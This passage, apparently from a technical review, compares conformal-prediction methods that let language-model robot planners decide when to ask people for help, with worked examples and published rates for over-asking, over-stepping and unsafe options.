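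Even when token probabilities are available, they can be misleading for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model has just written. If that reasoning ends by choosing the plastic bowl, the letter for the plastic bowl is likely to get nearly all the probability, even if the model would have chosen the metal bowl on another attempt. Repeated sampling can show this variation, because the model writes new reasoning each time.

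The simplest sampled score is the share of attempts that give a particular answer. When a model answers in free text instead of choosing a letter, the software first groups answers that mean the same thing.

Estimating a probability accurately this way takes many samples. Being 95% confident that an estimate is within 1 percentage point takes up to 9,604 samples (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01²). With 20 samples, the margin of error can be as large as 22 points. *API Is Enough* (2024), which introduces LofreeCP, a method for models without token probabilities, rejects precise estimation as impractical. Conformal prediction only needs scores in a useful order, so LofreeCP uses the frequencies to rank answers rather than to estimate probabilities.

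Frequencies from a small number of samples often tie. With 20 samples, every score is a multiple of 0.05, and an option that ties with the threshold stays in the set. LofreeCP therefore adds two further terms:

nonconformity score = −frequency + λ₁ · entropy − λ₂ · similarity

Entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers to a question are. Similarity measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of the most frequent answer, which helps distinguish answers with equal frequencies. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of each term.

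Entropy is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't change how those answers rank, but it can raise or lower all their scores relative to answers to other questions. When the samples vary widely, the entropy term makes every answer less likely to enter the set. This makes sense for factual questions, because in such cases the model often fails to produce the right answer at all.

The same entropy term could stop a robot from asking a question it should ask. Suppose two options have frequencies of 0.40 and 0.30 across 20 samples, and the threshold is 0.25. Both options pass, so the robot asks. If the entropy term lowers both scores by 0.10 and the threshold stays the same, only the first option passes and the robot acts, even though the model's answers were inconsistent.

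### Do methods without token probabilities give smaller sets?

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use token probabilities as giving stronger guarantees but requiring access to the model. Ashby and colleagues found that methods without token probabilities gave smaller sets on average and coverage closer to the target. These methods fell short of the target less often, although they exceeded it by slightly more. Ashby and colleagues had expected the methods with token probabilities to give smaller sets, because token probabilities contain more detail than a few sampled answers.

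One of these methods, ConU, scores an answer by how often the model gives answers with the same meaning and how similar the answer is to the other common answers. In the review's comparison at 90% coverage, ConU had the smallest average sets of the nine methods tested on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. Seven of the other eight methods used token probabilities or other internal data.

Ashby and colleagues suggest two reasons. Token probabilities are often badly calibrated, especially in models trained on human feedback, which tend to be overconfident. Repeated answers may also show whether the model consistently gives the same meaning, whereas token probabilities depend partly on its wording.

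Poor calibration is an incomplete explanation because it enlarges conformal sets only if it also ranks answers to different questions in the wrong order. Word choice also matters less for a planner like KnowNo, whose model only has to produce a letter. In the review, sampling had a larger advantage in free-text tasks than in multiple-choice ones.

Ashby and colleagues matched methods by dataset and target coverage, but they warn that the original studies differed in their language models, sampling temperatures and calibration set sizes. Too few studies reported the share of sets with more than one option, so the review compared average set size instead. It therefore doesn't show that sampling would reduce help requests.

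### When the right answer never appears

Small sets are less impressive if they can't contain the right answer. A method that builds its sets only from sampled answers will always miss when none of the samples is right. *MiRD* (2026) separates this risk from the risk of discarding a right answer that did appear:

P(miss) = P(not sampled) + P(sampled) · P(discarded | sampled)

If the right answer is absent in 10% of cases and the user tolerates 15% failures, the filter may discard it in at most 5.6% of the remaining cases, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.056 is about 0.15. If the right answer is absent in 20% of cases, no filter can keep failures to 15%.

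In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) uses "matchability" to mean the share of questions whose right answer appears among the samples. Coverage can't exceed this share, however low the threshold. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear. Across 30 combinations of datasets and models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mean coverage was 74% for the questions the classifier marked as promising and 65% overall.

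The classifier's mistakes limit the guarantee. If the right answer is absent for 20% of the questions the classifier marks as promising and the target is 90%, Azizi's theorem guarantees coverage between 70% and 80% for that group. A robot could ask for help whenever the classifier predicts that sampling will fail, but Azizi did not test this.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the right answer appears, with diminishing returns. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, analyse this using the missing mass, which is the probability that the right answer is not yet among the samples. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right, and the model samples them with the same probabilities. The missing mass is then:

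| Samples | Missing mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 1% |

The first four extra samples reduce the missing mass by 33 percentage points, while the last ten reduce it by only about 4. Noorani and colleagues therefore keep sampling for each question until the estimated benefit of one more sample falls below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off to fit an average budget, which lets them take more samples for the questions where more would help.

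In practice, the probabilities are unknown, so the missing mass (the total probability of answers not yet sampled) has to be estimated. The classical Good–Turing method divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples, since many one-off answers suggest that others have yet to appear. If 20 samples contain one answer 12 times, another six times and two more once each, the estimated missing mass is 2/20, or 10%.

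Noorani and colleagues also add a label, "everything else", for all the answers not yet sampled. A set that includes it always covers the right answer but gives the user little information. Their method gives a sampled answer a nonconformity score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Because the label's score is at least 1, it enters a set only after all the sampled answers. It enters first for the questions with the largest estimated missing mass.

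On three open-ended tasks with two language models, this method produced fewer sets containing "everything else" than earlier sampling methods, while keeping the coverage guarantee. The theory behind the stopping rule assumes that the model samples each answer with the true probability that it is right. The coverage guarantee doesn't need that assumption. But if a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, the missing mass would appear small, and sampling could stop too early.

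KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", has a similar purpose, but the model scores it like the other lettered options, not from an estimate of what is missing. If the model often fails to propose the right action and gives the fifth option a low score in those cases, the threshold falls and the robot asks more often.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, which takes only one or two calls. Ren and colleagues tested two basic versions. In Prompt Set, they prompted the model to list every option that might be right. This performed worst of all their methods, with 35% task success in the spatial test. In Binary, the model proposed one action and labelled itself "certain" or "uncertain". Binary did well at some success levels, but a user could not adjust either method to a target success level.

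Having the model state a number between 0 and 1 for each option solves this problem, because conformal prediction can set a threshold on that number. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* tested such stated numbers on a simulated task and two tasks with a real robot arm, such as placing a cup in one of two bins. The model, Google's Gemini-2.0-flash, scored descriptions of what the robot's possible movements would achieve. The target was 85% coverage.

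When the model stated its scores directly, the results showed either overconfidence or coverage well below the target, depending on how the software built the prediction sets. When it reasoned step by step first, it often classified unambiguous cases as ambiguous, and the robot asked for clarification in nearly 100% of cases. Under one of the rules for building sets, coverage also dropped sharply when the sets were smaller.

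The method that worked best split the question into parts. The model first listed what the person might have meant and gave each meaning θ a probability. It then scored each option y separately for each meaning. The final score was a weighted sum:

P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and every candidate movement leads to the right-hand hole. A model asked directly tends to choose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Suppose instead that the model assigns an 80% probability to the person being right-handed (all numbers here are invented). For a right-handed person, it scores the right-hand hole at 0.95 and "none of the above" at 0.05; for a left-handed person, it reverses these scores. The final score for the right-hand hole is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and "none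 of the above" gets 0.23, which is high enough to pass many thresholds, so the robot can ask.

With a conformal threshold, these scores met the coverage target and gave the best balance between coverage and clarification on all three tasks. But the test set had only 40 scenarios per task, so a measured coverage of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The calibration also aimed to include every acceptable option in the set, whereas KnowNo needs only one, so a robot calibrated this way asks more questions.

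*Conf-Gen* (2026) uses stated confidence to decide when a chatbot should ask for clarification. A language model rates how ambiguous a question is, and the chatbot keeps asking until the rating passes a calibrated threshold. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the question is unambiguous by the time the chatbot answers. On ClariQ, a collection of questions with clarifications, raising that probability led to more requests. A robot can use a single ambiguity rating to decide when to ask, but not to choose which options to offer the person.

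### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of KnowNo's tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. The robot-planning studies in Ashby and colleagues' review mostly used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Llama models. The newest models in those studies were Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-1B, which researchers tested on tasks other than KnowNo's. *CoFineLLM* uses Gemma-3-1B, a small model, as its planner and still relies on multiple-choice questions.

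*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* comes closest to a test with newer models. It used Gemini-3-flash-preview to describe the robot's predicted movements, but it used the older Gemini-2.0-flash for scoring because that model provides token probabilities, which the additional experiments required.

The help rates of PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would need help. A better model should need help less often when an instruction is clear, but some of KnowNo's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. When a person in the kitchen tests said "Put the Coke in the drawer", they were equally likely to mean either of two drawers.

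## Which help requests are unneeded, and how are they counted?

A help request is unneeded when the instruction has only one valid reading, because a competent robot could have acted without asking. When an instruction has several valid readings and only the person knows which one they mean, a robot that doesn't ask has to guess. A low help rate can therefore mean that a robot understands its instructions or that it guesses too often. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) argue in *Introspective Planning* that success rate and help rate cannot distinguish these cases, and propose several measures that can.

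### The minimum help rate

In the earlier example, every instruction fitted two bowls equally well. Suppose instead that only half of the instructions have two equally likely meanings and the rest are clear. A planner with perfect scores gets every clear instruction right. If it never asks for help, it also gets half of the ambiguous ones right by luck, so it succeeds in 50% + 25% = 75% of scenarios.

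Each question about an ambiguous instruction raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. If the robot asks in a share h of all scenarios and never wastes a question on a clear instruction, its success rate is 0.75 + h/2. This gives the lowest possible help rate for each target:

| Target success rate | Lowest help rate | Scenarios in which the robot guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
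| 85% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 95% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

An 85% target therefore allows the robot to guess on three out of five ambiguous instructions. More generally, if a share a of instructions is ambiguous and each of these has m equally likely meanings, the lowest help rate is

a − ε · m/(m − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Guesses fail more often when there are more meanings. If "near the bowl" could mean any of four sides, the minimum for 85% success rises from 20% to 30%.

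With perfect scores, KnowNo's single cut-off would not reach this minimum. For any target above 50%, both readings of every ambiguous instruction would score 0.5, equal to the threshold, so the robot would ask about all of them. Its help rate would be 50% and its success rate 100%. None of these requests would be unneeded in the sense used here, although the user's target didn't require all of them. Real scores rarely tie, so a real planner guesses when the model happens to give one reading a higher score, as KnowNo did with the top drawer.

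### Which ambiguities call for a question

Some instructions are ambiguous on paper but not to a sensible listener. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, collected 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous and a clear version, and sorted the ambiguous ones by the knowledge needed to resolve them:

- Preferences (42%). The person asks for coffee in "a mug", and there is a ceramic mug and a glass one. The robot should ask.
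- Common sense (42.5%). The person asks for toasted bread without mentioning the toaster. The robot should not ask.
- Safety (15.5%). The person wants food heated on a plate, and only some plates are safe in a microwave. The robot should normally work this out itself, though Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question more excusable when it concerns safety.

This division is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. People leave out what a listener can be expected to know, so a robot needn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and someone who wants them unwashed should say so.

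By this standard, KnowNo's question about the plastic and metal bowls is unneeded, because only the plastic bowl is safe in the microwave. Liang and colleagues also treat such instructions as unambiguous. A designer who wants the robot to check before heating anything would label these instructions differently and get a different count of unneeded requests from the same robot.

Ivanova and colleagues define a correct help rate, the share of tasks in which the robot asks when it should and doesn't ask when it shouldn't. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, KnowNo never asked on their tasks, so it scored 100% on clear, common-sense and safety tasks and 0% on preference tasks. Only 21% of the 2,000 tasks call for a question, so a robot that never asks would score 79% overall. The rate should therefore be reported separately for each type of task. With the small model Llama-2-7B, KnowNo asked in 54% to 58%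 of tasks of every type, which is little better than asking at random.

### Four kinds of error in ten scenarios

Liang and colleagues' measures compare the prediction set with the valid options, meaning those that follow the instruction safely. The ten invented scenarios below show how the measures work. The first four instructions are clear and the other six are ambiguous. Bold marks the option the person wants.

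| | Instruction | Valid options | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring me a Coke | **Coke** | Coke | acts, right |
| 2 | Bring me the apple | **apple** | apple | acts, right |
| 3 | Put the bowl in the microwave | **plastic bowl** | plastic bowl, metal bowl | asks, right |
| 4 | Put the tray in the oven | **metal tray** | plastic tray | acts, wrong |
| 5 | Bring me the soda | Coke, **Sprite** | Coke, Sprite | asks, right |
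| 6 | Bring me the soda | **Coke**, Sprite | Coke, Sprite, apple | asks, right |
| 7 | Put the Coke near the fruit | near apple, **near orange** | near apple, near orange | asks, right |
| 8 | Put the Coke in the drawer | **top**, bottom | top | acts, right by luck |
| 9 | Put the Coke in the drawer | top, **bottom** | top | acts, wrong |
| 10 | Bake some cookies | **glass tray**, metal tray | metal tray, plastic tray | asks, person stops it |

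The measures divide by different totals:

| Measure | Counts scenarios in which | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | the set contains the wanted option | all | 7/10 = 70% |
| Help rate | the robot asks | all | 5/10 = 50% |
| Over-ask rate | the robot asks about a clear instruction | clear instructions | 1/4 = 25% |
| Over-step rate | the robot acts and is wrong | scenarios in which it acts | 2/5 = 40% |
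| Exact set rate | the set matches the valid options | all | 4/10 = 40% |
| Non-compliant contamination | the set contains an option that doesn't follow the instruction | all | 1/10 = 10% |
| Unsafe contamination | the set contains an unsafe option | all | 3/10 = 30% |
| Unsafe rate | the robot acts on an unsafe option | all | 1/10 = 10% |

One of the robot's five questions was about a clear instruction, even though its help rate (50%) was lower than the share of instructions that were ambiguous (60%). It also failed to ask about two ambiguous instructions. The over-step rate includes only one of these, because the robot happened to guess correctly on the other.

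### Asking at the right moment, but the wrong question

In scenario 6, the robot is right to ask which soda the person wants, but it also offers an apple. Liang and colleagues use this example to show what the older measures miss. The scenario counts as a success because the set contains the Coke, and it adds one request to the help rate, just as a question about only Coke and Sprite would. Only the exact set rate and non-compliant contamination reflect the error of including the apple.

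The question about cookies is worse because it offers an unsafe tray and leaves out the glass one, so the person can't choose what they want.

The exact set rate does not distinguish small faults from large ones. Ivanova and colleagues instead divide the number of options in both the prediction set and the correct set by the number in at least one of them. The soda question with the apple scores 2/3, and the cookie question scores 1/3. They use this measure only for preference tasks where the choice is between objects. All the conformal planners they tested averaged below 20%.

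An exact set can also lead to an unneeded question. If a person asks for a cola and would take either Coke or Pepsi, the exact set contains both, so the robot asks. A robot that brought the Coke without asking would satisfy the person, but its set would not be scored as exact. This scoring puts KnowNo at a disadvantage because its set needs to contain only one acceptable option.

A single request may also take several questions to settle. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, study a simulated robot that has to find one particular object, such as a green cup among cups of several colours, by asking yes-or-no questions. They compare the number of questions with K, the fewest that would identify the object:

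efficiency = success / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

Success is 1 or 0. If K is 2, a robot that asks two relevant questions and succeeds scores 1. Its score would be halved if it also asked one irrelevant question, or if it asked only one relevant question and then picked the right cup by luck.

### What the denominators change

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen scenarios, with a target of 85%. The help rate was 72%, the over-ask rate 47.6% and the over-step rate 37.5%. The published percentages fit a test set of 63 clear and 137 ambiguous instructions, which gives these counts:

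| | Clear | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asked | 30 | 114 | 144 |
| Robot acted | 33 | 23 | 56 |

The robot asked about nearly half of the clear instructions, but these requests made up only 21% of all its requests because most of the instructions were ambiguous. In a home where 90% of instructions were clear, about 84% of the robot's requests would be unneeded if its threshold and its rates of asking about clear and ambiguous instructions stayed the same. Recalibrating on the new mix would change the threshold and therefore these rates. Ivanova and colleagues cite an 11% share of clarifications in instruction-following interactions, so test sets with mostly ambiguous instructions probably understate how much of a nuisance over-asking would be in daily use.

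An over-step rate of 37.5% is consistent with an 85% target. The robot acted without asking in 56 scenarios and was wrong in 21 of them. These errors make up 10.5% of all scenarios. The conformal guarantee limits failures only as a share of all scenarios, so a robot that asks 72% of the time and fails in 15% of all scenarios could have an over-step rate of up to 15/28, or 54%, and still meet its target. A user who wants to trust the robot whenever it acts without asking needs a limit on the over-step rate itself, which KnowNo doesn't provide.

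Separate test sets for clear and ambiguous instructions avoid some of these problems. On 200 clear instructions, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 36.5% with GPT-4. On 200 ambiguous ones, the rates were almost the same, at 86.5% and 85.5%. The better model, GPT-4, mainly reduced unneeded questions, which a single help rate for a mixed test set could not have shown.

### Comparing planners at equal success

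Two planners with perfect confidence scores can have different help rates just because their success rates differ. In the half-ambiguous example, raising the success rate from 85% to 95% raises the help rate by 20 percentage points, or two points for each point of success. Chance differences in measured success therefore matter too. With 200 test scenarios, a measured success rate of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which corresponds to about 5 points of help.

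Ren and colleagues encountered this problem when a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps. With a nominal target of 75%, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and Simple Set at 87%. Ren and colleagues then matched the two methods at 76% plan success, as in their kitchen tests, and Simple Set's help rate fell to 72%. About half of the original gap had therefore come from Simple Set's greater caution.

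Two conformal planners with the same target may not succeed equally often. In one test in *CoFineLLM*, planners with a 95% target reached 98.7% coverage.

A help rate measured at one success rate doesn't show how much help is needed at others. Plotting success against help for many thresholds gives the whole curve. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) adds a feasibility check to the scores. It varies the threshold from 0.0000001 to 0.7 and summarises the curve by the area under it. A larger area means more success for the same amount of help, averaged over the curve.

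Planners with equal areas can suit different users. Suppose planner C succeeds 80% of the time without help, and its success rate rises linearly to 100% as its help rate rises to 100%. Planner D starts at 70% but chooses its questions better and reaches 100% success at a help rate of 67%.

| | Planner C | Planner D |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Help rate at 85% success | 25% | 33% |
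| Help rate at 95% success | 75% | 56% |

C needs less help than D at 85% success but more at 95%. The area also gives weight to success rates that no user would accept, and it doesn't show whether a planner would meet its target after a designer chooses a threshold.

Areas are hard to interpret without knowing how ambiguous the instructions are. In the half-ambiguous example, a planner with perfect scores that asks only about ambiguous instructions has an area of 0.94, while one that chooses at random when to ask has an area of 0.88. Most of the area comes from the 75% success rate that both planners would achieve without asking, so a small difference in area can reflect a large difference in how well a planner chooses its questions.

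For tasks with several steps, planners can also be compared by the share of tasks they plan without asking for help, which *CoFineLLM* calls the verification rate. One of its planners asked for help at 12.7% of steps but planned only 41.2% of tasks without a request. The help rate per step therefore doesn't show how many tasks are interrupted. The verification rate does, but it counts a task with ten requests the same as a task with one. A robot that never asks has a perfect verification rate however often it fails, so this measure, too, is informative only when the planners succeed equally often.

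## Does reasoning before scoring reduce unneeded requests?

Reasoning removed nearly all of KnowNo's unneeded requests in one set of kitchen tests, where the model could draw on past cases that a person had labelled. In this method, which Liang and colleagues call introspective planning, the language model explains which options are valid and why before it scores them. With GPT-4, this cut the help rate from 72.0% to 60.5% without changing the success rate. Reasoning without labelled cases worked less well, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can make a model's scores less informative.

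### Learning from explained cases

The designer first builds a knowledge base of example scenarios. For each one, a language model proposes options and a person marks all the valid ones. The model then explains why the marked options are valid. In one scenario, a Coke, a Sprite and a sponge are on the counter, and someone asks the robot to dispose of "the can". The person marks both cans as valid, and the model explains that the instruction could mean either.

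The model is given the correct answer before it writes its explanation, so its reasoning can't lead it to a wrong answer. It may still give a poor reason for the right one.

The software stores each case under an embedding of its instruction, which is a list of numbers that represents the instruction's meaning. When the robot receives a new instruction, the planner works in four steps:

1. It retrieves the three cases whose instructions are most similar to the new one.
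2. The model reads these cases, proposes options for the new scenario and explains which of them are valid.
3. The model reads the options and its own explanation, then answers with a single letter. The probabilities of the letters are the scores.
4. The planner keeps every option whose score reaches the conformal threshold.

In an example about baking cookies, the model generates an explanation that a plastic tray is unsuitable for the oven but a glass or metal one would work. It then assigns scores of 0.58 to the metal tray, 0.32 to the glass tray and 0.04 to the plastic tray. Only metal and glass exceed the threshold of 0.15, so the robot asks the person to choose between them.

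The calibration scenarios go through the same four steps, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the explanations are bad. But the designer has to keep those scenarios out of the knowledge base. Otherwise the model would retrieve the marked answer to the scenario it was scoring, so the right options would score too high and the threshold would be too strict for new scenarios.

### How explanations raise the threshold

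A good explanation moves probability from invalid options to valid ones. This raises the scores of the right options in the calibration set, so the threshold rises too. The invented scores below show the effect, with the option the person wants in bold. The ambiguous scenario sets the threshold.

| Scenario | Scores without explanation | Scores with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, from the calibration set | 0.52, **0.22**, 0.26 | 0.58, **0.38**, 0.04 |
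| Clear, new | **0.60**, 0.25, 0.15 | **0.94**, 0.04, 0.02 |

Without an explanation, the threshold is 0.22. Two options in the clear scenario reach it, so the robot asks an unneeded question. With an explanation, the threshold is 0.38 and only the right option reaches it. Here either the higher threshold or the invalid option's lower score alone would have prevented the question.

If many instructions are ambiguous, the threshold can only rise so far, because when two options are equally likely to be what the person wants, the right one scores at most 0.5 on average.

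Bad explanations can lower the threshold. If the model explains confidently why a wrong option is the only valid one, the right option scores close to zero. If this happens too often, the planner approaches the all-or-nothing behaviour described earlier for scores of only 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated task with blocks and bowls. When the target success rate approached 100%, a few very confusing examples lowered the threshold so much that the sets became very large, with or without introspective planning.

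### Results in the kitchen

Liang and colleagues compared introspective planning with KnowNo on Mobile Manipulation, their name for the kitchen data from Ren and colleagues. Both planners used GPT-4, 400 calibration scenarios, 200 test scenarios and a target of 85%. The over-ask rate was 47.6% with KnowNo and 3.2% with introspective planning. Both planners succeeded in 83.0% of scenarios, so the difference did not come from one being more cautious.

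As in the earlier analysis of KnowNo, these percentages fit a test set of 63 clear and 137 ambiguous instructions. The numbers of requests are then:

| Instructions | KnowNo | Introspective planning |
|---|---|---|
| 63 clear | 30 | 2 |
| 137 ambiguous | 114 | 119 |
| All 200 | 144 | 121 |

Liang and colleagues don't publish counts, but their percentages imply that introspective planning made 28 fewer unneeded requests and 5 more requests about ambiguous instructions. The drop of 11.5 percentage points in the help rate therefore understates how much better it chose when to ask for help.

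In two of the published examples, introspective planning avoided an unneeded request and made a needed one that KnowNo missed. When a person asked for "the bowl" to go on the stove, KnowNo's set contained the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and "an option not listed here". Introspective planning kept only the metal bowl, because plastic could melt. When a person asked for "the sponge" and there were two, one clean and one dirty, KnowNo chose the clean one without asking, while introspective planning kept both and asked.

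In the earlier example of a home where 90% of instructions are clear, the reduction in help requests would be larger. Without recalibration, KnowNo would ask for help in about 51% of scenarios and introspective planning in about 12%.

Liang and colleagues also built a dataset, Safe Mobile Manipulation, which adds ovens, grills, trays, clothes and electronic devices to the original kitchen. Some of its instructions, such as drying a shirt in the microwave, are unsafe whichever option the robot chooses. The last column of the table below shows a version without a conformal threshold, in which the model names the valid options itself.

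| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exact set rate | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-compliant contamination | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe contamination | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

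With a conformal threshold, introspective planning asked for help less often than KnowNo and succeeded slightly more often. It offered fewer unsafe options but acted on an unsafe option in three scenarios, while KnowNo did so in two. That difference is too small to mean much, although a robot that asks for help less often gives people fewer chances to stop it.

Requests can't be counted the same way for this dataset because its published rates conflict. The over-ask rates fit 78 clear instructions, which leaves 122 others. But the direct version's help rate implies 135 requests, all of them about those 122 instructions.

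### Reasoning without corrected explanations

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Liang and colleagues tested it alone and with two methods that also show the model examples of past reasoning. Retrieval-Q-CoT retrieves the most relevant examples, and Auto-CoT picks varied ones. The model writes these examples without seeing the right answers, so some of the reasoning in them is wrong.

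The table compares versions of these methods in which the model names the set itself. Prompt Set, the simple method from the KnowNo experiments, uses no reasoning. The separate results for safety-related instructions come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Method | Success, all instructions | Success, safety-related only | Sets with an unsafe option, safety-related only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 55% | 31% |
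| Prompt Set with chain of thought | 87.5% | 47% | 54% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0% | 55% | 40% |
| Auto-CoT | 85.5% | 45% | 52% |
| Introspective planning | 96.5% | 93% | 6% |

Ordinary reasoning improved success overall, but on safety-related instructions it made the model more likely to include an unsafe option. Adding uncorrected examples brought little further improvement, which Liang and colleagues attribute to misleading explanations the model had written.

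With a conformal threshold added, Retrieval-Q-CoT asked about clear instructions far more often than introspective planning did across the range of target success rates. It made fewer wrong guesses at low targets, but its over-step rate barely fell as the target rose. Since both methods retrieve examples and reason before scoring, the corrected explanations probably account for much of the difference.

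Introspective planning had a smaller advantage over Retrieval-Q-CoT in unfamiliar scenes than on the original test scenarios, where the difference in success was three percentage points. On 200 scenarios with new objects and instructions, the direct version of introspective planning succeeded 92.0% of the time and asked for help 65.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% and 66.0% for Retrieval-Q-CoT. Introspective planning still produced exact sets more often in these scenarios, 84% of the time compared with 76%.

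### Why does the direct version succeed more often?

On the original kitchen data, the direct version reached 99.5% success with a help rate of 68.5%, which equals the share of ambiguous instructions. The conformal version's help rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its success rate was 16.5 points lower. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because conformal prediction guarantees success but is more conservative. They leave closing the gap to future work.

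The 85% target explains part of the difference. A conformal planner is designed to meet its target, not exceed it, so it shouldn't be expected to reach 99.5%. But a lower target should also mean far fewer questions. Suppose the direct version skipped some of its questions at random and guessed between two equally likely options instead. On average, half of those guesses would be wrong, so it could skip questions in 33% of scenarios before its success rate fell to 83%. It would then ask in only 35.5% of scenarios, whereas the conformal version asked in 60.5% at the same success rate. Even if every question had four equally likely options, the direct version would need to ask in only about 46%.

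Wrong explanations probably don't account for most of the remaining gap. The direct version reasons from the same retrieved cases, and its sets missed the wanted option in only one of 200 scenarios, while the conformal version failed in 34. By the counts above, the conformal version asked no question for 18 ambiguous instructions, so at least 16 of its failures involved either a clear instruction or a question that left out the option the person wanted.

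The single-letter question is a more likely cause. The model may have explained that two options are valid, but it then has to choose one letter. In the cookie example, both trays were valid, yet the metal one scored nearly twice as high as the glass one. If there are two drinks and two drawers, "Put that drink in the drawer" has four valid options, which average at most 0.25 each because the scores sum to 1. A model that names the set of valid options directly can include all four without splitting a fixed total among them.

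These low scores also affect the threshold. With 400 calibration scenarios and the safety margin described earlier, the threshold is the 44th-lowest score among the right options. If the calibration set has the same mix of instructions as the test set, about 274 of its scenarios are ambiguous, and the threshold probably comes from one where the person wanted an option that the model favoured less. Invalid options in other scenarios can reach a threshold that low. This fits the results on the safety dataset, where 27.5% of the conformal sets contained an option that didn't follow the instruction, compared with 5.5% of the direct sets.

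The threshold rule may add to the gap. Liang and colleagues cite a theorem about the smallest average set size as a reason to expect the least human intervention, but the theorem doesn't cover how often the robot asks for help. On exam questions, Wang and colleagues changed only the threshold rule and reduced the share of sets with more than one option by about 10%.

A designer could test these explanations by giving the conformal version a target near 99% and comparing help rates. The designer could also ask the model about each option separately, so that valid options no longer had to split a total score of 1.

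The direct version's lack of a guarantee also matters less because a designer can measure how often a fixed planner fails on fresh scenarios and calculate a bound on its success rate. If it fails once in 200 scenarios, the true success rate is at least 96.7% with 99% confidence, by the exact binomial bound. This requires that nobody used those scenarios to tune the prompts and that new scenarios come from the same distribution, which conformal prediction also requires. However, the direct version doesn't let the user choose a success rate in advance and trade some of it for fewer questions.

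### Calibrating over sets of options

Liang and colleagues tried to remove the competition between valid options by scoring whole sets. They asked the model whether a given set contained all the valid options and nothing else, and used the probability of a "yes" as the set's score. Conformal prediction then kept every set S whose score h(S) reached a threshold:

L(x) = { S : h(S) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

This guarantees that the collection L(x) contains the exact set of valid options with probability at least 1 − ε. The robot acts only if L(x) contains a single set with a single option.

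With this rule, introspective planning asked fewer unneeded questions than KnowNo or Retrieval-Q-CoT at targets from 70% to 95%, and had the lowest over-step rate. But the sets were very conservative, and Liang and colleagues judged the approach less effective than scoring single letters.

One reason is that similar sets are easy to confuse. Suppose the plastic bowl is the only valid option and the threshold is 0.20. If the model gives the set containing only that bowl a score of 0.70 and the set containing both bowls 0.25, both sets stay in the collection and the robot asks for help.

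The guarantee is also stricter than KnowNo's, which counts a lucky guess as a success. If an instruction has two valid options and the robot acts without asking, the exact set can't have been in the collection. With a target of 85%, the robot can act without asking on ambiguous instructions in at most 15% of all scenarios, even if its guesses are right. Scoring sets prevents more guesses but requires more questions, including some about options that the person would have found equally acceptable.

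It also takes more computation. Five options form 31 non-empty sets, and the model has to answer a yes-or-no question about each, while in KnowNo it only has to predict one letter.

### What introspective planning costs

Building the knowledge base takes human work in addition to labelling the calibration set. The model writes the explanations, but a person has to mark every valid option in each example, not just the intended one. In tests with GPT-3.5 on the original kitchen data, about 100 examples were enough for good performance, and using more than 200 brought no further gain. The safety dataset benefited more from additional examples at first, but the gains beyond 200 were small.

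At run time, the model reads three retrieved cases and writes an explanation, often several sentences long, before it scores the options. Each decision therefore takes more time and compute than with KnowNo, even when the robot doesn't need to ask. The planner needs no additional training, so a designer can update it by adding cases.

### Does reasoning make the scores overconfident?

A letter's probability partly reflects any reasoning the model has just written, which in introspective planning is the explanation. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured this effect by having seven language models answer each MMLU exam question twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. All seven gave their chosen letter a higher probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong.

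The table shows the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for four of the models. The last column covers only questions on which a model chose the same answer both times, so the model's accuracy could not change.

| Model | All questions, direct and after reasoning | Same answer both times, direct and after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
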